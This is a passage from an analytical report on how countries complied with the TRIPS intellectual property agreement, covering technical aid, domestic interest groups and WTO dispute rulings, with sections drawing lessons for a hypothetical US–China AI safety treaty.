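Countries in regional agreements with intellectual property clauses tended to comply earlier, but these agreements varied widely. Mexico belonged to the North American Free Trade Agreement, and Poland, Romania and Slovakia had ties to the European Communities. All four had valuable markets at stake, so their early compliance fits the enforcement theory. Several African countries belonged instead to regional intellectual property organisations, which could spare each government some of the work of drafting and administration,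 so their early compliance fits the managerial theory. Here too, governments that already favoured reform may have been more willing to join these agreements.

The greatest limitation is that this index, like the one Cardwell and Ghazalian used, scores only legislation. Hamdan-Livramento assumes that a country with a compliant law also meets the treaty's administrative requirements, since other members could otherwise bring a WTO case, but that assumption needs testing. The weak link with income therefore counts against the idea that poor countries cannot legislate, but it does not show that they can run courts and customs services to the standard TRIPS requires.

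### Help under Article 67

Article 67 obliges developed countries to provide technical and financial help to poorer members, on request and on terms that both sides accept. The help includes drafting laws, strengthening patent offices and training staff. Hold and Mercurio point out that the text doesn't specify how much help is enough. Paying for a training course might satisfy the obligation, or a donor might have to help until the recipient can carry out the agreement.

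Most of the help went to countries that needed it less. Donors concentrated on emerging economies such as Brazil and India, where the donors' own companies had the most to gain from better protection and local institutions could make good use of the help. Canada had no specialised programme in its aid budget, Australia's covered only the Pacific region, and Japan worked mainly through WIPO.

In 2005 WTO members tried to direct more help to least developed countries (LDCs) by asking each to submit a list of its needs, preferably by the start of 2008. By July 2013 only eight of the 34 LDC members had done so. Uganda, with British funding and outside consultants, produced a detailed $2 million programme. Bangladesh worked alone and submitted a one-page budget of about $71 million, including $14.5 million for community museums and research on traditional knowledge. Some donors thought their money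 should pay only for TRIPS compliance. None of the eight countries received substantial extra help as a result of its submission.

LDCs said they would have carried out the agreement if they had received the help, and donors said they would have helped if LDCs had treated the work as a priority. Both complaints have some truth. A ministry without specialists will struggle to write a detailed account of its need for them, but Hold and Mercurio also found that most LDCs had not made TRIPS a priority at home.

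Critics objected instead that the help promoted the laws donors preferred. Oxford researcher Carolyn Deere studied 107 developing countries and found that many had gone beyond what TRIPS required. *Disparities Seen In Developing Countries' TRIPS Implementation* (Saez, 2007) reports that fourteen of these were least developed countries, which did not yet have to apply most of the agreement. They included Niger, one of the poorest countries in the world. Most governments left the subject to their national intellectual property office, and large donors, including WIPO, strongly influenced those offices. Deere's *The TRIPS Implementation Game* (2008) describes capacity building as a key tool in a struggle over ideas and as decisive in many countries' choices. The countries most involved in the original negotiations had the most expertise and used the treaty's flexibilities most deliberately.

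Defenders of the programmes can reply that recipients had to request help and agree to its terms, and that some people in poor countries wanted strong protection. Saez quotes a UN trade official who said that local producers in West Africa were keen on patents for medicines, though he thought they overlooked the drawbacks. WIPO also changed its policy in 2007, when its members adopted 45 recommendations. Shahsikant describes how these call for assistance that responds to demand and includes advice on flexibilities. These replies have some force, but a formal request is weak evidence of what a country wants if the office making it depends on the donor for expertise. At the meeting Saez reported on, an Algerian diplomat said that WIPO had begun to cover flexibilities in its assistance only in the previous two years, long after many countries had rewritten their laws.

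Niger's case fits poorly with a simple version of the managerial theory. It had very little capacity, yet it passed more law than it had promised, probably because outsiders supplied the expertise. Outside help can evidently produce statutes, but they may not be the ones that best suit the recipient, and the recipient may still lack the staff to apply them.

The programmes continue. The Council for TRIPS reviewed reports on capacity building from developed countries and international organisations at its meeting on 12 and 13 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026). It also finished examining Samoa's laws and began examining Vanuatu's. In these examinations, the Council questions a government about its legislation, much as Chayes and Chayes would recommend. The WTO's summary describes workshops and other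 activities but gives no measure of whether earlier help improved enforcement.

### Unable or unwilling

LDCs may have sought repeated extensions because they could not carry out TRIPS or because they did not want to. Article 66 grants them extra time both because of their "economic, financial and administrative constraints" and because they need flexibility to build a technological base. The second reason is a policy choice, since a government with enough staff to run a patent system might still prefer to let local firms copy foreign technology for another decade.

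In 2005, some developed countries wanted to consider each LDC's request for more time separately, which would have required each country to show what it lacked and how long it needed to fix that. Members missed this chance to learn more when they granted a collective extension. It gave the same deadline to Bangladesh, which had a drug industry to protect, and to countries with hardly any industry.

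Comparing similar countries that did and did not receive help would provide better evidence. If customs seizures and court cases increased only where donors had paid for staff and training, lack of means would be the more likely explanation. If offices stayed idle even after receiving funding, unwillingness would be more likely. Researchers could also compare duties that cost about the same to carry out. A government that promptly collects royalties for local musicians but leaves foreign patent applications unprocessed has shown that it can run such an office. The mailbox duty was an especially good test of willingness, because a country with a working patent office needed little new capacity to store applications.

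Hamdan-Livramento found that most developing countries reached a high score in 2000 itself, whatever their income. This suggests that many governments could have legislated earlier but waited until they had to, although a government that had spent five years preparing would also have finished in 2000. Hold and Mercurio similarly found that neither LDCs nor donors engaged seriously between 2006 and 2013 without an imminent deadline. They suggest that members could have let the LDC deadline pass and promised not to bring disputes for a set period. The duty would have remained in force, which would have kept some pressure on LDCs to make progress.

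### Capable rivals

The United States and China have the lawyers, engineers and money to carry out almost any AI treaty they might sign. The managerial theory therefore implies that they would have few of the unintended failures common among least developed countries. If either had no testing law two years after promising one, its rival could reasonably infer unwillingness, whereas the same delay in Malawi might only mean that the ministry was short of staff. This reasoning is extrapolated from other treaties.

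Ambiguous terms would still lead to disputes. If an evaluation commitment banned any model that gave "significant help" to someone making a biological weapon, two competent laboratories could test the same model and disagree in good faith about whether its help was significant. A government could also use secret criteria to clear its own companies' models, much as the Reagan administration did to clear its missile-defence tests. The managerial remedy would be a joint body that could interpret such terms and revise the technical details, as many environmental treaties already allow.

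Capable governments also lose track of private firms. Inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, two countries with strong reasons and ample means to control such exports. A government could sincerely ban undeclared data centres and still miss one. Its rival would then have to work out whether officials had overlooked the site or were protecting it, and access to inspection records might help.

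Smaller parties might have difficulty complying, since a country could host large data centres without employing anyone qualified to inspect them. The record of Article 67 suggests that donors would help the countries that mattered most to their own interests, and would bring their own testing standards with them. Donors' focus on those countries might be useful for safety, since a country full of AI chips needs inspectors more than a country with none. Their use of their own standards could cause friction if China suspected American-trained inspectors of working for Washington, or if the United States suspected Chinese-trained inspectors of working for Beijing.

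Long transition periods would work poorly for AI because several generations of models could appear in five years. The mailbox is a more promising precedent, because it imposed a light duty at once to protect a more demanding one that came later. An AI treaty could require developers to register data centres and keep records of training runs from the first day, even if inspections began a year later. A no roll-back rule could stop governments from weakening their existing testing laws in the meantime.

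Patience with violations is the part of the managerial approach that would be hardest to apply to an AI safety treaty. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits, which work well enough although many drivers exceed them by ten miles an hour. The ABM Treaty survived years of argument over a misplaced Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk because that one radar did not threaten the treaty's basic bargain. Chayes and Chayes expect parties to demand stricter compliance when more depends on it. If a single secret training run could give one side a decisive advantage within months, the other could not safely spend years asking for an explanation.

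## The view that domestic interests decide which duties are carried out

The enforcement and managerial theories both treat a government as a single decision-maker that fears a penalty or lacks the means to comply. A third explanation starts with groups inside the country, such as drug makers, publishers, patients and ministries, that want different things from intellectual property law. On this view, a government carries out the duties that strong domestic groups support or at least tolerate. When a strong group objects, the government delays or interprets vague treaty wording in a way that lets it do less.

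### Niger and Brazil

The United States put heavy pressure on Brazil, which nevertheless kept broad powers to override patents. Niger faced no comparable pressure, yet its laws were stricter than TRIPS requires. According to Deere's *The TRIPS Implementation Game*, over a third of the WTO's 106 developing-country members had a broad range of such stricter provisions.

Deere attributes the variation to a combination of outside pressure and domestic politics, especially a government's expertise, how widely it consults and how well its ministries coordinate. Brazil had helped lead the opposition to TRIPS, so its officials knew the text well. It also ran a large HIV treatment programme, which gave it a reason to care about the price of patented drugs. In French-speaking Africa, where governments relied on donors for expertise, a regional intellectual property system also shaped the law. An Algerian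 diplomat quoted by Saez said regional offices sometimes made decisions that applied in individual countries without national discussion.

Niger therefore fits the domestic theory only loosely, because Deere does not attribute its strict laws to a powerful local industry.

Deere also found that countries protected some rights more strongly than others. Brazil wrote many grounds for compulsory licences into its patent law but protected copyright for longer than TRIPS required. South Africa gave biotechnology stronger patents than it had to, but used the treaty's safeguards to keep essential medicines accessible. A general fear of trade penalties would not produce this mixture, although threats aimed at particular industries might.

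Winanti's doctoral thesis, *External Pressures or Domestic Politics* (2011), compared American pressure on developing countries with the timing and strictness of their laws. Winanti counted pressure as substantial if a country had been on the US Priority Watch List for more than one year or had been placed in a more serious category. The table gives the number of countries in each group, using Deere's classification of their laws.

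| National law compared with TRIPS | Substantial US pressure | No substantial US pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter than required | 4 | 24 |
| Meets the minimum | 12 | 11 |
| Below the minimum | 0 | 18 |

Winanti concludes that American pressure was neither necessary nor sufficient for a country to change its law. The figures support this for laws stricter than TRIPS requires, since only four of the 16 countries under substantial pressure adopted them. But none of the 16 fell below the TRIPS minimum, while 18 of the other 53 countries did. Pressure may therefore have led countries to meet the minimum, as the enforcement theory predicts.

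The comparison is rough for two reasons. Twelve of the eighteen countries below the minimum were least-developed countries, which still had time to comply. The measure of pressure also leaves out pressure applied through trade agreements, so Mexico counts as free of substantial pressure even though the North American Free Trade Agreement contained its own intellectual property rules.

### Drug makers in India, ministries in Indonesia

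Winanti then examined India and Indonesia, which had both seemed unlikely to comply but had different political systems. Companies and campaigners could influence parliament directly in India, while ministries made most of the decisions in Indonesia.

India's patent law of 1970 protected most inventions for fourteen years, but it protected methods of making food and medicines for only five to seven. Its drug companies became skilled at copying foreign products. The United States withdrew trade preferences worth $80 million in 1992, but India still put off the main patent reforms until the end of its transition period in 2005. It strengthened copyright and trademark law much more easily, and in places went beyond what TRIPS required, although foreign pressure on those subjects was weaker. Indian rights holders wanted the changes, and no strong group opposed them.

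Patent reform became easier when some Indian drug companies moved from copying medicines to developing them. They wanted access to rich countries' markets and now had their own inventions to protect. Foreign enforcement also helped by giving supporters of reform an argument to use against their domestic opponents. After India lost the WTO case about its mailbox for patent applications, members of the ruling party warned parliament about retaliation and damage to the country's reputation.

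In Indonesia, drug manufacturers with good political connections helped block early attempts at patent reform. The small businesses that made counterfeits lacked such connections and could not stop stronger copyright and trademark laws. The government paid more attention to foreign demands when it needed foreign buyers and investors, first after its oil income fell in the 1980s and again after the financial crisis of 1997. Officials also became more favourable to intellectual property over time, but Winanti could not establish whether they had learned from experience, absorbed foreign ideas or responded to inducements.

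One weakness of the domestic theory is that, in almost any country, a researcher who already knows what the government did can find a group that wanted it. To predict what a government will do, the researcher would have to identify the strong groups and their preferences beforehand. Winanti acknowledges that this takes detailed knowledge of each country and may never produce a general model of compliance. Winanti's thesis also covers legislation and does not establish how well the two countries it studies enforced it.

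### Foreign companies and HIV patients

For a statistical test, Brandl, Darendeli and Mudambi (2019), in *Foreign actors and intellectual property protection regulations in developing countries*, used patents to measure the strength of local firms and of multinationals from rich countries. For 60 developing countries between 1993 and 2005, they calculated each group's share of each country's American patents in drugs, electronics, computers and software. They then scored how each country adopted TRIPS, from one (early and without local amendments) to five (late and with amendments).

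Countries adopted TRIPS faster and with fewer changes where multinationals held a larger share, and more slowly and with more changes where local firms did. The estimated effect of local firms was about three times as large. The multinationals' effect was stronger in countries that had borrowed more from the International Monetary Fund, which has sometimes made better intellectual property protection part of its loan negotiations.

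These results fit the theory, but the study did not observe any lobbying. Multinationals may also prefer to do research in countries where they already expect good protection. Brandl and colleagues adjusted for how strong protection was at the start, which partly addresses this problem.

Brandl and colleagues' scores are also hard to reconcile with Deere's account. Brazil and Argentina both receive a one, the score for the fastest and strictest adoption, although the United States took both to the WTO over their patent laws. The scores cover the date of ratification and certain changes to the enforcement provisions, whereas Deere examined how countries used the treaty's flexibilities. A government can adopt a treaty quickly and still give itself wide powers to license patents.

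Patients are a different kind of interest group, because they are numerous but have less money. In 2000, only about one in a thousand people living with HIV in Africa had access to antiretroviral drugs, and treatment could cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year. Political scientists used this crisis to test whether public need affects how governments write patent law. They recorded when WTO members' laws, between 2000 and 2012, allowed compulsory licences for three reasons:

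- the licence would serve the public interest
- the owner was not using the patent in the country
- one patent prevented the use of another

The researchers then estimated how various conditions sped up or delayed each change, controlling for factors such as income, population and research spending. Democracies where fewer patients could get HIV treatment wrote the public interest into their laws sooner. Countries where companies were using fewer HIV drug patents were quicker to allow licences on unused ones. Countries where drug patent ownership was concentrated also tended to be earlier in adopting rules on patents that block one another, but that result came mostly from industrialised countries.

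This supports the idea that voters' needs can shape how a country uses a treaty's flexibilities, but it does not show that patients received more medicine. Most developing countries had the power to issue compulsory licences by the end of 2007, but according to *The TRIPS Implementation Game*, fewer than fifteen governments had used it. The power may still have helped some of the others, since a health ministry can mention it when negotiating drug prices.

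### How a vague word becomes national law

Negotiators sometimes choose wording that each side can read in its own way, which diplomats call constructive ambiguity. In the TRIPS talks, governments disagreed about when a state should be able to override a patent, but none wanted the trade round to fail over it. Article 8 therefore recognises that members may need "appropriate measures" to prevent the "abuse" of intellectual property rights, without defining either phrase. Article 31 normally requires a firm to seek a voluntary licence on "reasonable" commercial terms before a government can override the patent, but the treaty does not define "reasonable" either.

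The disagreement continued in national parliaments. Argentina and Brazil both amended their laws in 1996. Argentina linked abuse to anti-competitive behaviour by a dominant company. Brazil also allowed a compulsory licence if the owner failed to manufacture the product in Brazil within three years. A foreign company that competed fairly but imported all its pills could therefore lose its exclusive rights in Brazil, even if it had not committed abuse as Argentina defined it.

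Other governments can accept such a definition, try to renegotiate the treaty or bring a case. In 2000, the United States brought cases against both countries. Its argument against Brazil relied on Article 27, which bars countries from making patent rights depend on whether products are imported or made locally. Brazil had a serious reply, because TRIPS incorporates rules from the Paris Convention that list failure to work a patent as an example of abuse.

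The United States challenged only the manufacturing requirement in Brazil's law, not the separate provisions on abuse of patent rights and abuse of economic power, according to an American news release reprinted in International Information Programs' *U.S., Brazil Send HIV/AIDS Dispute to Consultative Mechanism* (2001). The vaguest wording in the law therefore caused less trouble than the manufacturing requirement, which was a precise three-year rule.

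### Why both sides may prefer to settle

In June 2001, Brazil and the United States moved their dispute from the WTO to a new bilateral forum, without either having to change its view of what TRIPS meant. Brazil kept the manufacturing clause but agreed to notify the United States before using it, and the United States reserved its right to bring the case again.

An example with invented figures shows why leaving the question open could suit both the United States and Brazil, even though each thought its own reading was correct. Suppose the United States had a 60 percent chance of winning. A victory would have been worth $100 million to its companies, but a defeat would have cost them $200 million, because other countries could have copied a clause that WTO judges had approved. On average, the case would have lost them $20 million. For Brazil, which had never used the clause, suppose a victory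 was worth $20 million and a defeat would have cost $50 million. With a 40 percent chance of winning, it would have lost $22 million on average.

The participants gave other reasons. The US Trade Representative, Robert Zoellick, said that litigation was not the most constructive approach, especially because Brazil had never used the clause. In Intellectual Property Watch's *Brazilian Legend Celso Amorim Recounts Negotiation For TRIPS Flexibilities*, Celso Amorim, then Brazil's ambassador to the WTO, recalled that Brazil had requested consultations about a similar American rule, which tied some patents to production in the United States. He did not know which reason mattered most, but said the Americans "gave up".

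Settlements can still favour the stronger party. Argentina settled in 2002 and, as Winanti reports, amended its patent law the following year to meet its side of the settlement. *A Review of WTO Disputes on TRIPS* (Syam, 2022) counts 42 TRIPS disputes and argues that some settlements pushed developing countries into standards stricter than TRIPS requires. A settlement can therefore reduce a government's freedom to interpret a vague treaty term even when the term itself stays unchanged.

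### Section 3(d) of India's patent law

In 2005, when India had to start granting patents on medicines themselves, its parliament used another gap in the text. TRIPS requires patents for inventions that are new and involve an inventive step, but it does not define those terms. Section 3(d) of India's law refuses a patent on a new form of a known substance unless it brings an "enhancement of the known efficacy".

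A company might patent a drug in 2006 and a more stable crystal form of it in 2016. In a country with a lenient test for new patents, the second patent could last until 2036, ten years after the first expired. To get the second patent in India, the company would have to show that the crystal form worked better as a treatment. This rule benefits India's large generic drug industry and the patients who buy its products.

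India refused the Swiss company Novartis a patent on a form of its cancer drug Glivec, and Novartis lost its challenge in India's Supreme Court. Syam describes the refusal as a use of TRIPS flexibilities. Drug companies object that section 3(d) adds a test TRIPS does not mention, and that it falls mainly on medicines although TRIPS forbids discrimination between fields of technology. But foreign governments were slow to seek a ruling. According to Winanti, the only TRIPS complaints against India up to the end of 2010 concerned its earlier failure to provide for drug and farm-chemical patents during the transition.

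### Lawful choices or broken promises

Many developing countries would deny that India and Brazil were avoiding their duties. Developing countries had accepted TRIPS under pressure, and its open wording was one of the few concessions they obtained. India and Brazil used that concession when they chose their own definitions. Rich countries had long adjusted patent law to suit their own industries. Britain, for instance, stopped granting patents on chemical compounds in 1919, when German chemical companies threatened British ones. Deere also reports a 2002 World Bank estimate that TRIPS would cost India a net $903 million a year and Brazil $530 million.

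In November 2001, WTO ministers meeting in Doha gave this argument official support. In a declaration on public health, they said that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" members from protecting public health. They also affirmed that each member could choose its grounds for compulsory licences and decide what counted as a national emergency. Some governments have nevertheless held back from using this freedom. Syam cites a study that found that the prospect of WTO complaints had generally led countries to do more than TRIPS requires.

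Rights holders reply that developing countries received better access for their textiles and farm goods in return for promises about patents, and should not take those promises back by redefining them. The Doha ministers also repeated their commitment to TRIPS and left "abuse" and "reasonable" undefined, so both sides could quote the declaration. In Brazil, for example, the "public interest" includes matters of primary importance to the country's technological or socioeconomic development, according to a document on Brazilian patent law published by WIPO. With a definition that broad, a government could present help for a local manufacturer as a health measure.

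Rights holders also argue that companies will develop fewer medicines if governments can easily override patents. Syam answers that approvals of innovative medicines have declined since TRIPS while prices have risen. This is a fair challenge to the more optimistic forecasts, but many other factors affect how many new drugs reach patients, so the decline does not establish what patents contribute.

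The developing-country argument is stronger for some rules than for others. Section 3(d) is easier to defend as health policy than Brazil's manufacturing requirement, because it sets a test of medical benefit and applies to Indian and foreign inventors alike. Imported pills work as well as local ones, although local production might make supplies more secure.

### Who would define a "frontier model"

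If the domestic theory is right, the strongest groups in each country would also decide which parts of an AI treaty were carried out. This is an inference from patent law, where the strongest groups are different.

AI companies would probably support duties that suited their market position. A leading company that already tested its models thoroughly might welcome an evaluation commitment, especially if smaller competitors found it expensive. A company trying to catch up might ask for delays. These preferences could change, as they did among India's drug makers and in China, where interest in patents grew as Chinese companies obtained them. A country could therefore implement the treaty more or less strictly over time without any change in the treaty itself.

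Security services would have more influence over an AI safety treaty than any group had over TRIPS. They would probably resist a compute commitment that brought foreign inspectors into data centres used for classified work. Their government might carry out the commitment fully at commercial sites and claim a national security exception for the sites that worried its rival most.

The HIV study suggests that public pressure would work best where people could see the harm and vote on it. A wave of fraud or a fatal accident might lead a democracy to pass strict testing laws. A secret training run would have no visible victims, and Chinese citizens have fewer ways than American voters to force a change of policy.

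Vague terms would make it easier for all these groups to get what they wanted. Suppose a treaty required tests on every "frontier model" but did not define the term. A government whose country's largest model had taken 8 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train could set the threshold at 10²⁷, so that its testing law applied to none of the country's existing models. A rival whose developers achieved similar abilities with less computing power could copy the threshold and exempt even more of its industry.

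The term "adequate safeguards" would cause the same difficulty, because governments could set different standards and still say they had kept their promise. One might accept a filter that stopped 95 percent of requests for help with weapons, while another demanded 99.9 percent. Out of a million such requests, the first filter would let through 50,000 and the second 1,000.

Rivals might also leave these terms undefined for the same reasons that Brazil and the United States settled their dispute. Neither rival would want a ruling that forced it to open a laboratory or restrict its best company. But Brazil's disputed clause did little damage while it was unused, whereas a weak safeguard could cause harm as soon as a company released an AI model. American officials could also read Brazil's published law and object to it, which they could not do with a secret rule for a military laboratory.

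Negotiators could reduce the problem by requiring each party to publish its definitions, and a list of the models those definitions cover, before the treaty takes effect. TRIPS members notify one another of their laws, but usually after they have joined. Earlier disclosure would let a government see how a rival interprets the agreement while the government can still refuse to ratify it.

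## What dispute rulings changed, and what they left alone

The three theories differ on what a legal ruling adds. Under the enforcement theory, a ruling matters because it permits a penalty. Under the managerial theory, it settles what an unclear duty means, after which a capable government should comply. Under the domestic theory, it gives an argument to domestic groups that already wanted the change, and achieves little where those groups are weak. TRIPS cases allow a rough comparison. Governments that lost cases changed many laws but left others unchanged for decades, and governments rarely brought cases over how another country's police and judges behaved.

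### From complaint to retaliation

A WTO case begins with consultations. If those fail, a panel, usually of three people, hears both sides and writes a report. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. WTO members then adopt the result unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it.

A country that loses a WTO dispute gets a "reasonable period" to change its law or practice. If it misses the deadline, it can offer compensation, and if the two sides cannot agree on that, the winner can ask to retaliate. An arbitrator limits the retaliation to what the breach costs the winner. Both remedies are temporary measures until the loser complies, but that can take a long time. The Congressional Research Service's *WTO Dispute Settlement* (2012) listed fourteen cases that the United States had lost and not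 fully resolved.

A European case against an American rule on confiscated Cuban trademarks took six years to reach the point of retaliation, according to dates in USTR's *Section 211 Omnibus Appropriations Act of 1998*.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| The European Union requests consultations | 7 July 1999 |
| The two sides hold talks | September and December 1999 |
| The EU requests a panel | 30 June 2000 |
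| The panel reports | 6 August 2001 |
| The EU appeals | 4 October 2001 |
| The Appellate Body reports | 2 January 2002 |
| WTO members adopt both reports | 1 February 2002 |
| The United States' time to comply runs out | 30 June 2005 |

On the last of those days, the EU agreed not to request retaliation yet, and the United States agreed not to object that a later request came too late. In other cases, WTO members have authorized retaliation. In December 2025, for example, they let the EU retaliate against the United States in a dispute over olives, as *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US* reports.

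### What the loser keeps

A country that loses a WTO dispute normally has to stop breaking the rule, but it does not have to pay for the harm it caused before the deadline for complying.

Suppose a country lets its bars and shops play foreign music without paying, which saves them $40 million a year and costs foreign songwriters the same amount. Another government complains at once. Consultations, the panel and the appeal take two years, and the country loses and gets a third year to comply. If it repeals the exemption on the last day of that year, its businesses keep $120 million and the country pays no penalty. If it keeps the exemption for two more years, it may face retaliation worth $40 million a year. That would offset the gains from those two years, but not the first $120 million.

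The limit on retaliation can also leave a violation profitable. Downs and colleagues argued that a penalty must at least cancel out what the violator gains, but a WTO arbitrator bases the limit on what the victim loses. If the exemption were worth $60 million a year to the country's businesses and cost foreigners $40 million, the country would still gain on balance under full retaliation.

There is a case for not penalizing governments for what they did before a ruling. Governments might never have accepted compulsory rulings that also required compensation for past breaches, and a government that can end a breach without owing compensation has less reason to keep fighting the case. But this also lets a government with good lawyers breach the agreement for the first few years without penalty.

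### Twenty-three cases, then three

Governments brought 23 TRIPS disputes between 1996 and 2000. From 2001 to early 2008, when Fukunaga was writing, they brought three: a Brazilian counterclaim against the United States, an Australian complaint that overlapped with an existing American case against the EU, and an American case against China.

The drop in cases is odd because complainants had done well. They won at least one TRIPS claim in eight of the nine cases that reached a decision, and more than half of all the disputes ended in settlements. Developing countries' main transition period had also just ended, so scholars had expected more cases. Fukunaga doubts that the early victories frightened governments into complying, because the same procedure covers every WTO agreement and cases under the others did not drop in this way.

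Fukunaga's own explanation is that the Council for TRIPS had cleared up many defects in national laws, so most of the remaining complaints were about how laws were applied and about ineffective remedies, and such complaints are much harder to win.

A European complaint against Canada shows why it is hard to prove that a country will misapply a law. Canadian law let firms make and stockpile patented products during the last months of a patent, so that they could sell copies as soon as it expired. The panel ruled against the stockpiling. The EU also argued that the rules discriminated against medicines, because their legislative history suggested they were aimed at drugs, although their wording covered every industry. Canada promised to apply them to all industries, and the panel accepted this because the EU could not cite a case where Canada had done otherwise. A complainant may therefore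 be unable to prove that officials will misapply a law until they have done so.

Even if a complaint about the behaviour of a country's courts succeeded, it would be hard to establish whether that country had then complied. Anyone can read a statute to check that a government has repealed the offending clause, but a government can prove that its courts have changed only as new cases arise, and private parties decide when to bring most of them. In a dispute over aircraft subsidies, outside TRIPS, Canada changed some wording in a programme's documents, Brazil objected that this was not enough, and Canada won.

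Complaints about ineffective remedies also lack a baseline. A country is probably in breach if 90 percent of its broadcasters use films without permission, and probably not if 0.1 percent do, but TRIPS does not specify whether 5, 10 or 30 percent would be a breach. If a panel picked a number, every government would know how much piracy it could safely tolerate. Lawyers also disagree about whether TRIPS requires results. Bradford Smith of Microsoft read its enforcement rules as performance standards, while the legal scholar Carlos Correa thought a member had met the general duty to deter infringement once its law provided injunctions, damages and seizures.

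One case of this kind did change what happened in practice. In 1998, the United States complained that Greek television stations regularly showed American films and programmes without a licence. It did not allege any gap in Greek copyright law. Greece passed tougher enforcement legislation, four stations closed, and the two governments settled before a panel could rule. Unlike people who sell fake handbags, stations are few, they broadcast their infringements to the public, and the state presumably had supervisory powers over them.

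Fukunaga infers governments' motives largely from complaints they did not bring, and other motives are possible. Rich countries may have feared that suing poor ones would discredit the WTO, as Fukunaga also suggests, and the United States could seek stricter rules through trade agreements instead. The later record is consistent with Fukunaga's general account but does not prove it. Syam counts 42 disputes by 2022, which implies about sixteen more in fourteen years, or roughly one a year, if the two counts use the same criteria. In the late 1990s there were nearly five a year. Rich countries brought 25 of the first 26 cases, but later complainants included Cuba, Honduras and Indonesia, which challenged Australia's plain packaging for tobacco.

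### India's mailbox

The ruling against India is the clearest example of one that changed a law. India said it had set up the mailbox for drug and farm-chemical patent applications by administrative instruction, although its Patents Act still required patent offices to refuse them. The United States requested consultations in July 1996 and won before a panel. India appealed, arguing that it should judge what its own law meant.

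The Appellate Body disagreed. Fukunaga contrasts this with the deference Canada received. The Canadian rules left officials some discretion, so a promise about how they would use it mattered, whereas the Indian rules left officials no discretion. India amended its patent law in 1999.

This case fits all three theories. The United States could have retaliated, the ruling removed any doubt about what the duty was, and reformers used the ruling in parliament. The duty was also undemanding, and compliance was easy to judge, because the duty concerned a written rule and a filing system.

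Rich countries also change their statutes in response to complaints and rulings. Japan extended its protection of old sound recordings in January 1997, within a year of an American complaint and without waiting for a ruling. Canada amended its patent law after losing a case about how long patents lasted.

### Bar music and Cuban rum

The United States is the main exception. American law lets many bars, restaurants and shops play music from radio and television without paying the copyright owners. The EU challenged this in WTO case DS160. In 2000, the panel accepted a narrow exemption for small businesses with the kind of equipment found in homes, but ruled that a broader one, covering between 45 and 73 percent of the businesses concerned, broke TRIPS.

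Arbitrators put Europe's loss at about €1.2 million a year. In 2003 the United States agreed to pay a lump sum of $3.3 million under a temporary arrangement that expired in December 2004. The United States has not changed the law. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), it promises to "continue to confer" with the EU and Congress. In July the EU replied that it wanted to resolve the case as soon as possible, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026). By then the American status reports had reached addendum number 247. At the arbitrators' rate, Europe's losses since the arrangement expired come to about €27 million.

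The managerial theory explains little here. The United States has ample legal staff, did not appeal the ruling, and has had a quarter of a century to act. The domestic theory explains more, because every congressional district has bars and restaurants, while European songwriters have no vote. The small sum is consistent with the enforcement theory, since it gives the EU little reason to start a trade fight. It also makes the case weak evidence of what the United States would do if defiance carried a large penalty.

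The Cuban trademark case, DS176, ended differently. It concerned Section 211 of a 1998 US spending law, which restricted trademark rights connected with businesses that Cuba had confiscated without compensation. The dispute was largely about Havana Club rum, which a Cuban state company sells abroad with the French firm Pernod Ricard and Bacardi sells in the United States. The EU lost on the main point, since the Appellate Body confirmed that members may decide who owns a trademark. But it also found that parts of Section 211 discriminated by nationality.

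The United States left those parts in place for almost 23 years. *Public Law 118–137* (2024) then deleted the words that had confined them to "designated nationals" (in practice, Cuba and its citizens) and their successors. It also extended the rule from courts to executive agencies, such as the patent and trademark office, and limited it to people who knew, or had reason to know, that they were acquiring a confiscated name. In the Congressional Record's *No Stolen Trademarks Honored in America Act of 2023* (2023), Representative Jerrold Nadler said the bill included technical amendments to ensure compliance with "certain international obligations", while the other speakers talked about Cuba's thefts and Bacardi's rum.

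Congress removed the discrimination by applying the rule to everyone. The companies behind the European complaint gained nothing. According to the German broadcaster DW, the new law prevents the Cuban company from renewing its American trademark, which was due for renewal in 2026, and Bacardi may try to register the name itself. USTR still lists the dispute as pending, but its account covers nothing after 2005, and the case was not among the four on which the United States filed status reports in April 2026. No WTO panel appears to have judged the amendment. The ruling probably affected the amendment's wording, but Congress acted when an American company and Cuban exiles wanted a stricter law.

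### Permission to copy

A small country that wins a case against a large one may have no useful way to retaliate. If Antigua put tariffs on American goods, its own shoppers would pay more and American exporters would hardly notice. Cross-retaliation would let the winner retaliate in another field or under another agreement, for example by allowing local firms to copy the loser's music or medicines. To get permission, the winner must show that retaliating within the same field or under the same agreement would not be practicable or effective, and that the circumstances are serious enough.

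Three countries have won this right, all in disputes that had nothing to do with intellectual property.

| Winner and loser | Dispute | What the WTO allowed | What the winner obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador against the EU | Banana imports | Up to $201.6 million a year, from 2000 | A settlement in 2001 and, with other Latin American exporters, a deal on lower banana tariffs in 2009 |
| Antigua and Barbuda against the United States | Online gambling | Up to $21 million a year; arbitrators set the sum in 2007 and members authorised it in 2013 | No settlement |
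| Brazil against the United States | Cotton subsidies | A sum that varied by year, about $830 million for 2010, part of it outside trade in goods | $147.3 million a year for its cotton industry from 2010, then a final $300 million in 2014 |

None of the three ever suspended intellectual property rights. Brazil came closest in 2010, when it published a list of American goods for higher tariffs and began consulting on which patents and copyrights to suspend. The United States offered money before either step took effect. American drug and film companies had a lot to lose in a market as large as Brazil's. Antigua has about 100,000 people, so copying there would have done Hollywood little harm. It also had to consider its dependence on tourism and banking.

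The United States tried to end Antigua's case by withdrawing its own WTO commitment on gambling. As of 2012, the withdrawal could not take effect until the two countries settled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *WTO Dispute Settlement*. Antigua therefore still had a legal claim but no good way to enforce it.

Brazil used its right to retaliate to win a settlement in which the United States paid Brazilian cotton growers for years while continuing its own subsidies. Brazil had reason to be satisfied, but African cotton farmers, who were also hurt by the subsidies, received none of the money.

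### A pirate broadcaster and the security exception

Article 73 of TRIPS lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in a war or other emergency in international relations. A government that could decide for itself when the article applies could excuse almost any breach. A panel first applied the article in DS567, a case Qatar brought against Saudi Arabia.

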